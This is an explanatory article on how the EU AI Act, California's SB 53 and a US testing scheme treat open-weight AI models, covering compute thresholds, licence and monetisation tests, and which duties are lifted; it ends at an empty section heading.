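# How AI model laws treat openly released models: exemptions, limits and enforcement

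## What openly released models are and why they strain model-level laws

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and a fairly short program to run them can use the model without the developer's help or permission. Most rules for AI models are better suited to a model that a company keeps on its own servers and customers use over the internet. Authorities in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington have each had to decide how to treat open-weight models, and they have reached different answers.

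### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a language model into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns grammar and broad knowledge from trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly scraped from the internet. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a far smaller set of better examples. In the last stage, alignment, developers use people's preferences between possible answers to turn the model into something like a chatbot that follows instructions, and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. All three stages change the same weights, so anyone who has the weights can continue training where the developer stopped, at a small fraction of the original cost. For example, a hospital can fine-tune a downloaded model on its own records, but a criminal can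 also fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests.

Neither can happen with a closed model unless the developer cooperates. The user sends text to a server and gets back only the answer, so the developer can log or filter requests, suspend an account or replace the model. A downloaded model sends nothing back to the developer. Its user can run it at home for the price of hardware and electricity, or pay another company to host it, as the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) points out.

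The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, sorts models by three components: training data, weights and code. ChatGPT and Claude are closed. An open-weight model comes with only its weights. To meet the Initiative's test of "Open Source AI", a developer must also publish the training code, and either the data or a detailed account of how it was put together. Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, is one of the few well-known models that go that far. Researchers inserted new facts into Olmo's training data to study how the model memorised and forgot them, which required the full dataset and saved intermediate versions of the model. With the weights alone, outsiders can test what a model does but have much less evidence about why it does it.

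People often call any downloadable model "open source", but a model with public weights can fail a legal test of openness because of its licence. Developers and their customers have commercial reasons to favour release. In August 2026, Microsoft published a letter arguing that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia and more than 250 other organisations signed it, according to *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026).

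### What a model-level law requires

Many AI rules apply to how a system is used. If an employer screens job applicants with a biased system, anti-discrimination law applies to the employer. A model-level law instead gives the developer duties based on the model itself, however it is later used. The two main examples are the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many products, and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025.

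The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), or GPAI guidelines, explain how the Commission interprets the Act. This interpretation doesn't bind courts, but it guides enforcement. Documentation is the lightest of the usual duties. Under the Act, a provider (roughly, whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market) must keep technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Their providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. SB 53 regulates similar matters in a different way. Brookings' *What is California's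 AI safety law* lists safety frameworks, incident reports, internal governance and whistleblower protection.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Those measures can include withdrawal, which stops further supply of a model, and recall, which aims to retrieve copies already supplied.

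### One fault, two kinds of release

Suppose a developer learns that a certain phrasing gets its model to write working malware, although the developer had trained it to refuse. A regulator orders the developer to fix the fault within a week.

If the model is closed, the developer can carry out the whole order. It blocks the phrasing with a filter the same day, then retrains the model and replaces the file on its servers. Every user gets the repaired version from the next request onwards, and no customer has a copy of the old one. The developer may even be able to identify from its logs who found the flaw.

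Now suppose that the developer published the weights six months ago and that 5,000 copies sit on laptops, university clusters and the servers of hosting companies. The developer can retrain this model too and upload a second version, but that doesn't change the existing copies. The developer cannot update them and doesn't know who holds most of them. A filter on its own servers doesn't help either, because requests to those copies don't pass through it. Reputable hosts will probably switch to the new version, but someone who wants malware has good reason to keep the old one, and could also fine-tune the new one until it misbehaves in the same way.

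The developer has obeyed the order if "fix" means "publish a repaired version". If it means that the faulty version must no longer be available to anyone, no developer of an open-weight model can comply. Eiras and colleagues, who argue that the benefits of open models outweigh their risks, still count it as a net negative that such models "cannot be rolled back or forced to update".

Slater traces the trouble to an assumption that lawmakers rarely state: that one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens downstream. His example from outside AI is a 2025 California law that requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup. That suits Windows, but many versions of the free operating system Linux are made by volunteers and have no central accounts. Legislators revised the text so that it no longer covers those who distribute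 an operating system under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it.

He concludes that duties should follow an actor's actual knowledge and control, and he does not ask for a general exemption. Until publication, the developer of an open-weight model has exactly as much control as the developer of a closed one. The same principle that excuses open-weight developers from tracking down copies after release could therefore justify stricter testing beforehand. Some duties are also no harder to meet for open models. For example, a description of the training data is as easy to write for an open model as for a closed one.

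Once hundreds of people have fine-tuned a model and republished their versions, it is no longer obvious whose model a faulty copy is, or whether the original developer should be responsible for it.

### Training compute and the legal thresholds

AI model laws need a way to identify powerful models, preferably before one causes harm, without requiring risk assessments for every student project. They usually rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models have tended to grow more capable with more parameters, data and compute, so *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats compute as a proxy for capability and a threshold as a first filter for closer scrutiny. The European Commission favors the measure because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number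 that developers can estimate easily, though it also calls the proxy imperfect.

For a standard ("dense") large language model the estimate takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (in practice, the number of weights) and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training program works out how to correct it. The Commission applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

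6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Another model in the same annex has only 1.7 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 3.7 × 10^23 floating-point operations, about five times that of the larger model.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design rather than a dense one. They consist of many sub-networks and send each token through only a few, so only a small share of their parameters is active for any given token. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters. The GPAI guidelines give no separate rule for this design. Their short formula uses total parameters but applies only to dense models, while their general method, which multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass, leads to the active count. For a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 30 billion of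 them active, and 20 trillion training tokens, active parameters give 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Total parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26, more than thirty times as much, and would put the model above every threshold in the table below. The EU's Joint Research Centre also names complex architectures as a difficulty for such estimates in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*.

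A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The GPAI guidelines accept either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. For the systemic-risk threshold, the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even discarded samples. It excludes safety evaluations and, if the model learned from the outputs of a larger "parent" model (distillation), the parent's training. A small open-weight model can therefore learn much from a very large one and stay below the threshold, even though the parent exceeded it.

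| Training compute above | Law | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU AI Act, as the GPAI guidelines interpret it | A model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as a general-purpose AI model |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | The law presumes systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | A general-purpose foundation model counts as a frontier model |

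The lowest threshold is only indicative. The Commission gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech, which is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. The middle threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. California's threshold counts later fine-tuning and other material changes as well as the first training run, as the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Releasing a model's weights publicly changes none of the three thresholds, so any special treatment of open models has to come from elsewhere in the rules.

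### Three legal designs

The EU partially exempts providers that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and meet some further conditions. They do not have to prepare the documentation for authorities and downstream companies, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of training content. If the model has systemic risk, the exemption does not apply, and the provider has the same duties as the provider of a closed model.

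SB 53 does not exempt open models, but it applies only to developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP, and their duties depend on revenue. According to a California Assembly analysis, only large frontier developers must write safety frameworks, while those with revenue below $500 million must produce a less demanding transparency report. Most open-weight developers fall below these thresholds. However, the California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and call for further legislation.

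The third design, a full exemption, belongs to a voluntary testing scheme rather than a law. An executive order of June 2026 told US security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participating developers give the government access to a model above the benchmark for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework officials showed to companies in August covers only closed-source models and says that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as applying to models made by US companies.

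Because the scheme is voluntary, an exemption from it relieves a developer of little, and this one may not last. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were already considering extending the framework to open-weight models in the week of the briefing. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that such models would be included once they reached the frontier. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, so the evidence for the exemption comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

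These designs can treat the same model differently. Suppose an American company with $100 million in revenue releases a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP online, free and under an open licence, to users in Europe and California. In the EU, the model exceeds the threshold for presumed systemic risk, and the company must meet every duty in the chapter unless it can rebut the presumption. In California, the company has no duties under SB 53. If the model had been trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, California would require the lighter transparency report, and if the company's revenue also exceeded $500 million, a full safety framework. The White House scheme, on the August terms, would not apply to the model at any size.

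## Which duties the EU AI Act lifts for open models and which it keeps

Articles 53 and 54 of the EU AI Act place five main duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The partial exemption for open models lifts three of these: the two documentation duties and the duty of providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Providers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content.

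### The duties one by one

The provider of a qualifying open model does not have to write the technical documentation described in Article 53(1)(a). This documentation is for the authorities, not the public, and records how the developer trained and tested the model, along with the evaluation results. The European Commission's FAQ on its GPAI guidelines also lists the model's architecture, data, computing resources and energy consumption. Providers who are not exempt must keep the documentation current and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

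Article 53(1)(b) requires providers to give integrators, the companies that build a model into their own products, enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their duties under the Act. Providers must do this without being asked. The FAQ lists intended tasks, acceptable use, input and output formats, integration instructions, and the origin and curation of the training data.

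Lifting this duty has a limited effect because a model qualifies for the exemption only if its developer publishes usage information. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this as including at least the model's input and output types, capabilities, limitations and technical means of integration. Integrators mainly lose the account of the training data and the provider's duty to keep the information up to date.

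Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they put a model on the market there. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the provider has written the documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and deals with the AI Office alongside the provider or in its place. A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Article 54(6) lifts the duty to appoint a representative for open models on the same terms as Article 53(2) lifts the documentation duties. An American or Chinese developer of an exempt open model therefore needs no representative in the EU to check that it has met the duties that remain.

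One of those is the copyright policy in Article 53(1)(c). EU law lets developers copy protected works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but rightsholders can opt out unless the mining is for scientific research. After an opt-out, the developer needs permission. The policy must therefore explain how the developer will find and respect opt-outs. According to recital 106 in the adopted text from the Council of the European Union, this holds wherever the training took place. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before a law's articles. They guide interpretation but create no duties themselves.)

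The public summary of training content required by Article 53(1)(d) follows a Commission template. Under recital 107, the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. The provider could list the main datasets and describe the other sources in prose. The AI Office monitors whether a provider has a copyright policy and a summary, but under recital 108 it is not to check the training data work by work.

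Providers of open models must also cooperate with the authorities under Article 53(3). The open-source exemption covers only points (a) and (b) of the article's first paragraph, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows. The AI Office can therefore still question an open model's developer, although the developer may not have the documentation needed to answer.

| Duty | Open model that qualifies | Other model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
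|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, Art. 53(1)(a) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for integrators, Art. 53(1)(b) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for providers outside it, Art. 54 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Art. 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Art. 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with authorities, Art. 53(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
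| Notice to the Commission, Art. 52(1) | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity, Art. 55 | No | No | Yes |

### Innovation, transparency and the limits of both

Recital 102 gives two reasons for treating open models more leniently, and the guidelines repeat them. Open models can contribute to research, innovation and growth. They also count as highly transparent if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

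The legislators lifted these particular duties because paperwork describing a model adds less when the public can already inspect it. Innovation cannot explain the choice, since dropping the copyright policy requirement would also save developers money and give them more freedom. The Act keeps the duties on copyright and training data because, according to Recital 104, an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the dataset or about how the developer complied with copyright law. Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights without the data, and nobody can get a list of the books used in training by reading the weights.

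Transparency best justifies the exemption from giving information to integrators, since much of that information has to be public anyway. It is a weaker reason to waive the technical documentation. An authority can download an open model and run its own tests, which it could do with a closed model only if the provider gave it access. But the weights do not reveal how much energy the training used, how the developer trained the model or what the developer's own tests found. The guidelines give the same two reasons for all three exemptions, but transparency hardly justifies waiving the duty to appoint a representative. Cost is a better reason, because a small team that gives a model away may have no European revenue to pay one.

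### A worked example

Suppose a Canadian company trains a dense language model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The formula from the previous section gives its training compute:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That amount of training compute is 18 times the threshold above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose, and 18% of the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. In October 2026, the company puts the weights online for free, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. It also publishes a description of the architecture and a guide to using the model. This example assumes that the release meets the Act's licence requirements and that the company does not monetise the model in a way that would fail the Act's test.

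The company owes four things:

- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs
- a public summary of the training content that follows the Commission's template
- cooperation with the Commission and national authorities when they use their powers
- evidence that it meets the copyright and summary duties, either by following the Commission-approved code of practice or by some other adequate means

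The provider of an exempt open model does not have to write the technical documentation, prepare an information package for integrators, appoint a representative in the EU or notify the Commission. It should still keep a record of its compute estimate, since the exemption depends on the model not having systemic risk.

Small changes to the facts would change this list. If the licence allowed only research use, the exemption would not apply and the company would owe the three lifted duties. If the company trained the same model on about 56 trillion tokens, the model would cross the systemic-risk threshold, and the duties in the last column of the table would apply unless the company persuaded the Commission otherwise. If the company had released the model before 2 August 2025, it would owe the same duties but would have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If it also launched a chatbot built on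 the model, the chatbot would be an AI system, and separate duties would apply to it.

### Open-source systems are a separate matter

The Act distinguishes models from systems. Recital 97 describes a model as an essential component of a system that needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. Weights on a download page are a model, which becomes part of a system when someone builds an app that loads them and answers questions.

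Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* counts four open-source exemptions in the Act: Article 53(2); Article 54(6); Article 25(4), which concerns suppliers to the makers of high-risk systems and leaves out general-purpose models; and Article 2(12), which covers systems. Article 2(12) has the most generous wording, but it does not lift any of the duties that Articles 53 and 54 place on the developer of a model. People who quote only its statement that the Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences" may wrongly conclude that open-source AI is outside the Act altogether.

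Even for systems, the exemption does not apply if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or if the system falls under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) describes Article 50 systems as those that interact directly with people. Article 50 also requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video.

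Article 2(12) exempts a free and open-source program that sorts a user's holiday photographs. If its author adapts it to rank job applicants and releases it for that purpose, it becomes a high-risk system and loses the exemption. A free and open-source chatbot is subject to Article 50 even if it only tells jokes.

Article 2(12) exempts developers from few duties, because the Act's main duties for systems apply to these three categories. Outside them, the most general duty is the Article 4 duty to support AI literacy among staff, which legislators softened for everyone in 2026.

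### Research and non-commercial releases

A provider can also fall outside the model duties in two ways that do not depend on an open licence. People often confuse these with the open-source exemption, but they remove all the duties, including those on copyright and training data, which the exemption keeps.

Article 2(6) of the Act excludes models specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which marks the 2026 amendments, shows both paragraphs unchanged. A laboratory can thus train and test a model without any duty under Article 53, but the pre-market exclusion ends when it places the model on the market.

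The other route depends on what counts as placing a model on the market. A provider does this by first making the model available there, which Article 3(10), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. A company that gives weights away to attract customers for its cloud service is probably acting commercially, while a student who uploads a model as a hobby probably isn't. Recital 109 supports this reading because it excuses people who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes and only encourages them to comply voluntarily.

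The Commission seems to have had the same distinction in mind when it set its threshold for general-purpose models. In a footnote to the guidelines, it says it raised the figure it first proposed because several of its reference models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits that had trained them only for research. It considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

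Harder cases fall between the company and the student, such as a university that trains a model on a chipmaker's donated hardware and publishes the model for anyone to use. An open licence may weaken a claim to the research exclusion in Article 2(6), because the exclusion requires research to be the sole purpose and an open licence permits every use. A research-only licence fits the exclusion better, but it disqualifies the model from the open-source exemption. A developer who chooses a research-only licence and then fails to meet Article 2(6) could face the full set of duties if the release was commercial.

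### How the exemption came about

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained no open-source exemption. An exemption for models was hardly necessary, because the proposal regulated AI systems according to their use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, legislators turned their attention to the models behind such products.

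In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act that put duties on developers of "foundation models", later called general-purpose models. It exempted AI components released under free and open-source licences, unless they were part of a high-risk system or of one subject to the bans or the transparency rules. The exemption expressly excluded foundation models, so an open language model would have had the same duties as a closed one.

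In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and three other organisations objected jointly. They asked for clearer protection for people who share components in public repositories, and for duties on foundation models that small and non-profit developers could meet. In November, France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for foundation models. The Paris company Mistral, which had released its first open-weight model that September, argued publicly that the Act should regulate applications, not the models underneath. One of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs.

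In December 2023, negotiators agreed to keep binding duties for general-purpose models, reserve the heavier ones for models with systemic risk, and give open models without systemic risk the partial exemption now in Article 53(2). Parliament, which had refused to exempt any foundation model, accepted this exemption. The three governments had wanted codes of practice instead of law, but under Article 53(4) the codes are only one way for providers to show that they comply. The talks were private, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from Mistral and the French government and how much from the open-source groups, whose request was closer to the final text.

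Parliament's exemption covered "components", but an undated later draft in Algolia's *Article 2* exempts open-source "systems" from the Act's obligations unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. The final Article 2(12) keeps that structure.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to simplify the Act's application. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), leaves Articles 53, 54 and 2(12) unchanged. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changes only Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general legal force.

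The omnibus still affects open-source systems, because the exceptions in Article 2(12) refer to parts of the Act that it changes. It gives developers of high-risk systems, including open ones, until December 2027 or August 2028 to meet the main requirements, depending on the type of system. It also adds two bans to Article 5, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026 and cover systems released under an open licence.

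A provider breaks these bans if its system is intended to produce such material, as "nudification" apps are. It also breaks them if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can obtain without "significant technical modification". The regulation does not define a significant modification, so it is unclear whether an hour of fine-tuning an open image generator would count. Recital 12 makes some allowance for open releases. When people get around the safeguards, the corrective measures required of the provider must be reasonable given how it distributed the system. The bans apply to systems, not models. Under the distinction in recital 97, a developer who publishes only the weights of an image model has not yet supplied a system, but someone who packages those weights with an interface has.

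## Which releases count as open under the law

Under the AI Act, a developer's documentation duties depend on how it releases its model. To lift them, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) require a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and recital 103 rules out charging for the model. The Act does not define a free and open-source licence, so the European Commission's GPAI guidelines set out three tests, covering the licence, monetisation and publication. A release must pass all three, but none requires the developer to publish its training data or code.

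### What the licence must allow

The exemption applies only if the licence grants the rights to access, use, modify and distribute the model. Anyone interested must be able to obtain the model without paying. The developer may verify users for safety or security reasons, but it may not unfairly exclude people, for example because of their country of origin. The licence must guarantee that the developer will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model or charge for it. Users must be free to modify the model and to distribute the original or their own version.

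A licence can count as open even if it requires attribution, which usually means crediting the authors and keeping their copyright notice. It can also be "share-alike", requiring anyone who distributes the model or a modified version to use the same or comparable terms. Without a share-alike clause, a company may turn its modified version into a closed commercial product.

The Commission also gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence: restriction to research or non-commercial use, bans on redistribution, extra licensing for services above a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses.

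Safety restrictions are harder to judge because the guidelines are inconsistent about them. Under paragraph 80, a licence should allow use "without any restrictions" other than attribution and share-alike terms, but paragraph 84 lets developers include "specific, safety-oriented terms" restricting uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users.

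Paragraph 84 of the guidelines probably creates an exception to paragraph 80, since it would otherwise have no effect. But the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which could give more weight to recital 102, under which users can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" an open model.

Even if the exception stands, its limits are unclear. A ban on designing biological weapons would surely meet the conditions, but a ban on use by the developer's competitors would not, because it singles out a group of users and has nothing to do with safety. A ban on all military use is harder to judge. Some military uses endanger lives and rights, but the ban would also cover harmless ones, such as translating recipes.

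### What counts as monetisation

A developer can fail the monetisation test without charging for the download. The developer fails if it lets academics use the model for free but charges companies, or if it charges for use above a certain scale. It also fails if users have to buy support, training or maintenance to get access, or if the model will not work without a paid service. If the developer offers the model only on its own platform, charging for entry or showing paid advertisements to people who enter for free also counts as monetisation.

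Most open-weight developers can easily avoid the hosting problem because they put the weights on a public site where anyone can download them. They can then sell access to the same model on their own servers as an optional service. The Commission also lets them sell support, extensions and premium versions with advanced features, as long as the open model remains free and usable without them. A company can therefore give away a small model to attract customers for a stronger one.

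As a small exception, the Commission disregards payments between microenterprises. EU law generally defines a microenterprise as a firm with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or total assets.

The Commission also treats it like monetisation if people must hand over personal data to obtain or use the model, unless the developer processes the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. Many developers make people fill in a form with their name, email address and employer before downloading a model. A form used only to screen users for security could be acceptable. If the sales department also uses the addresses to find customers, the release does not count as open, even if its licence is fully open.

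### What the developer must publish

The developer must publish the weights, along with information on architecture and use that is clear enough for people to run, change and redistribute the model. The weights and the configuration file that usually comes with them reveal much of the architecture, but someone has to describe how to use the model and what its limitations are.

Many developers don't fully document their models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) collected data on about 3 million model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Only 66% had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, and the study did not check whether the cards contained anything useful. It cites an earlier study of 32,111 model cards, which found that developers rarely filled in the section on limitations. Many models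 on Hugging Face are probably too small or too narrow to count as general-purpose, so their developers need no exemption. But the developer of a general-purpose model could lose the exemption just by leaving the limitations section empty.

### How real licences fare

| Licence | Deciding term | Likely result under the licence test |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 and MIT | Copies must keep the licence text and notices | Passes |
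| Meta's Llama 4 licence | Companies above 700 million monthly users need a separate licence | Fails |
| Moonshot's modified MIT licence for Kimi K2 | Very large products must display the model's name | Probably passes |
| Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 | Larger hosting companies need a separate agreement | Fails |
| Responsible AI licences (RAIL) | Users may not put the model to certain listed uses | Uncertain |

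Apache 2.0 and MIT are ordinary software licences that let anyone use, change and sell the licensed material for any purpose, as long as copies keep the licence text and copyright notices. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) records that OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for its gpt-oss models in August 2025. A developer who picks either licence still has to pass the other two tests.

Meta's Llama licence does not qualify as open because a company must ask Meta for a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Only a handful of companies are that big, but the Commission lists extra licensing above a threshold of monthly users as an example of a disqualifying term, and it makes no exception for high thresholds.

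*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes other unusual terms. Anyone who redistributes the model must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who distributes a new model trained with Llama or its outputs must start that model's name with "Llama". The display requirement is a form of attribution, but the naming requirement goes beyond attribution and could be another reason the licence doesn't count as open under the law. A clause that withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU could also be a reason. The Open Source Initiative also rejects Meta's description of Llama as open source.

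The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition. Any commercial product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K2" on its user interface. The condition depends on scale, which counts against it, but it requires only a credit and not Moonshot's permission. The Commission accepts restrictions that ensure attribution, so the licence probably counts as open.

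Moonshot AI wrote a new licence for Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. The licence keeps the display requirement and adds a rule for companies that sell access to language models. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in combined revenue over any 12 months, it "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before any commercial use. A European cloud company with $25 million in annual revenue could run K3 internally without asking, but it would need Moonshot's consent to sell access to the model.

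That requirement fails the licence test even if Moonshot gives its consent for free. If Moonshot charges, the release also fails the monetisation test. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 may also exceed the systemic-risk threshold, in which case no licence could exempt it. Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a separate licence, "kimi-k3.1-pro", for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the result for K3 does not automatically apply to that model.

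RAIL licences let people use, change and redistribute a model but forbid a list of harmful uses. The language model BLOOM and early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion have RAIL licences. The Stable Diffusion licence forbids, among other things, using the model to give medical advice, to defame or disparage people, or to make fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights.

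Under paragraph 84, the ban on automated decisions looks acceptable because it protects fundamental rights. The ban on medical advice is doubtful because it applies both to a hospital that has carefully tested its system and to a person guessing at drug doses. A ban on disparaging people covers much lawful criticism. The guidelines leave open whether one disproportionate term disqualifies the whole licence, so a developer who uses a RAIL licence cannot be confident of the exemption.

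*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds that leading releases still rely on custom licences, partly because developers and lawyers have not agreed on how open-source licensing should apply to weights, which are not source code.

### The Open Source Initiative's stricter definition

The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. The definition requires disclosure of the code and either the data or a detailed account of it. It also requires open-source licences for every component, as *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) notes. It is meant to secure the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. The AI Act's list of rights is almost the same but has "access" in place of "study", which is the freedom that most depends on having the data and the code.

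A model can therefore pass one test and fail the other. A developer that publishes weights under Apache 2.0 and reveals little about its data can qualify for the EU exemption but not for the Initiative's label. A RAIL licence always fails the Initiative's test, which requires that users be free to use the system for any purpose, but the Commission might accept it. The Initiative allows developers to sell open-source products, so a developer could meet its definition and fail the EU monetisation test.

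In September 2026, the Open Source Initiative welcomed the growing support for open weights but wrote that they "allow you to exercise some freedoms, but not all". It believes that being able to study a model matters more now that AI is part of everyday life and security incidents are increasing.

Others think the Initiative asks for too little. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) notes numerous criticisms of the Initiative's decision not to require the data itself. On the Initiative's own forum, juliaferraioli started a long discussion of this in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. A researcher can learn from a description that the developer used "books from the web", but needs the data to check whether a particular novel was among them. Researchers also need the data to repeat the training exactly, or to check whether a model solved a test problem or was trained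 on the answer.

The main reply is that developers often have no right to publish their data. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* identifies copyright, privacy and producers' rights as obstacles to open training collections. A model trained on patient records could never be open source if its developer had to publish the records, even if the developer released everything else. This is a good argument for accepting a detailed description of the data instead in such cases. It is less convincing for a developer who scraped public websites and keeps the list of sites secret to avoid lawsuits.

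Some users don't need the data. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, and found that its members judge openness by what they can do with the weights and care more about control over their own tools than about formal definitions. The paper concludes that critics who look only at definitions can miss how much people build on partly open releases.

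Shortly before the guidelines appeared, De Gregorio (2025) warned in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* about two possible readings of "free and open-source". If the EU required open data, most current open-weight models, including those of Mistral and DeepSeek, would lose the exemption. If it required only public weights, powerful and risky models might escape scrutiny. The Commission chose a middle course, disregarding training data but interpreting licences strictly. De Gregorio overstates both dangers. The provider of a model that fails the tests but poses no systemic risk owes only the ordinary duties, not the heavier ones he mentions, and models with systemic risk lose the exemption whatever their licence.

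If the exemption exists to encourage innovation, the Commission was right not to require the release of training data, because companies can build on a model without it. The decision is harder to defend if the exemption exists because open models are transparent. The Act still requires a public summary of training content, but this is a partial substitute because it only has to describe the data in broad terms. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

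### Measuring open-washing

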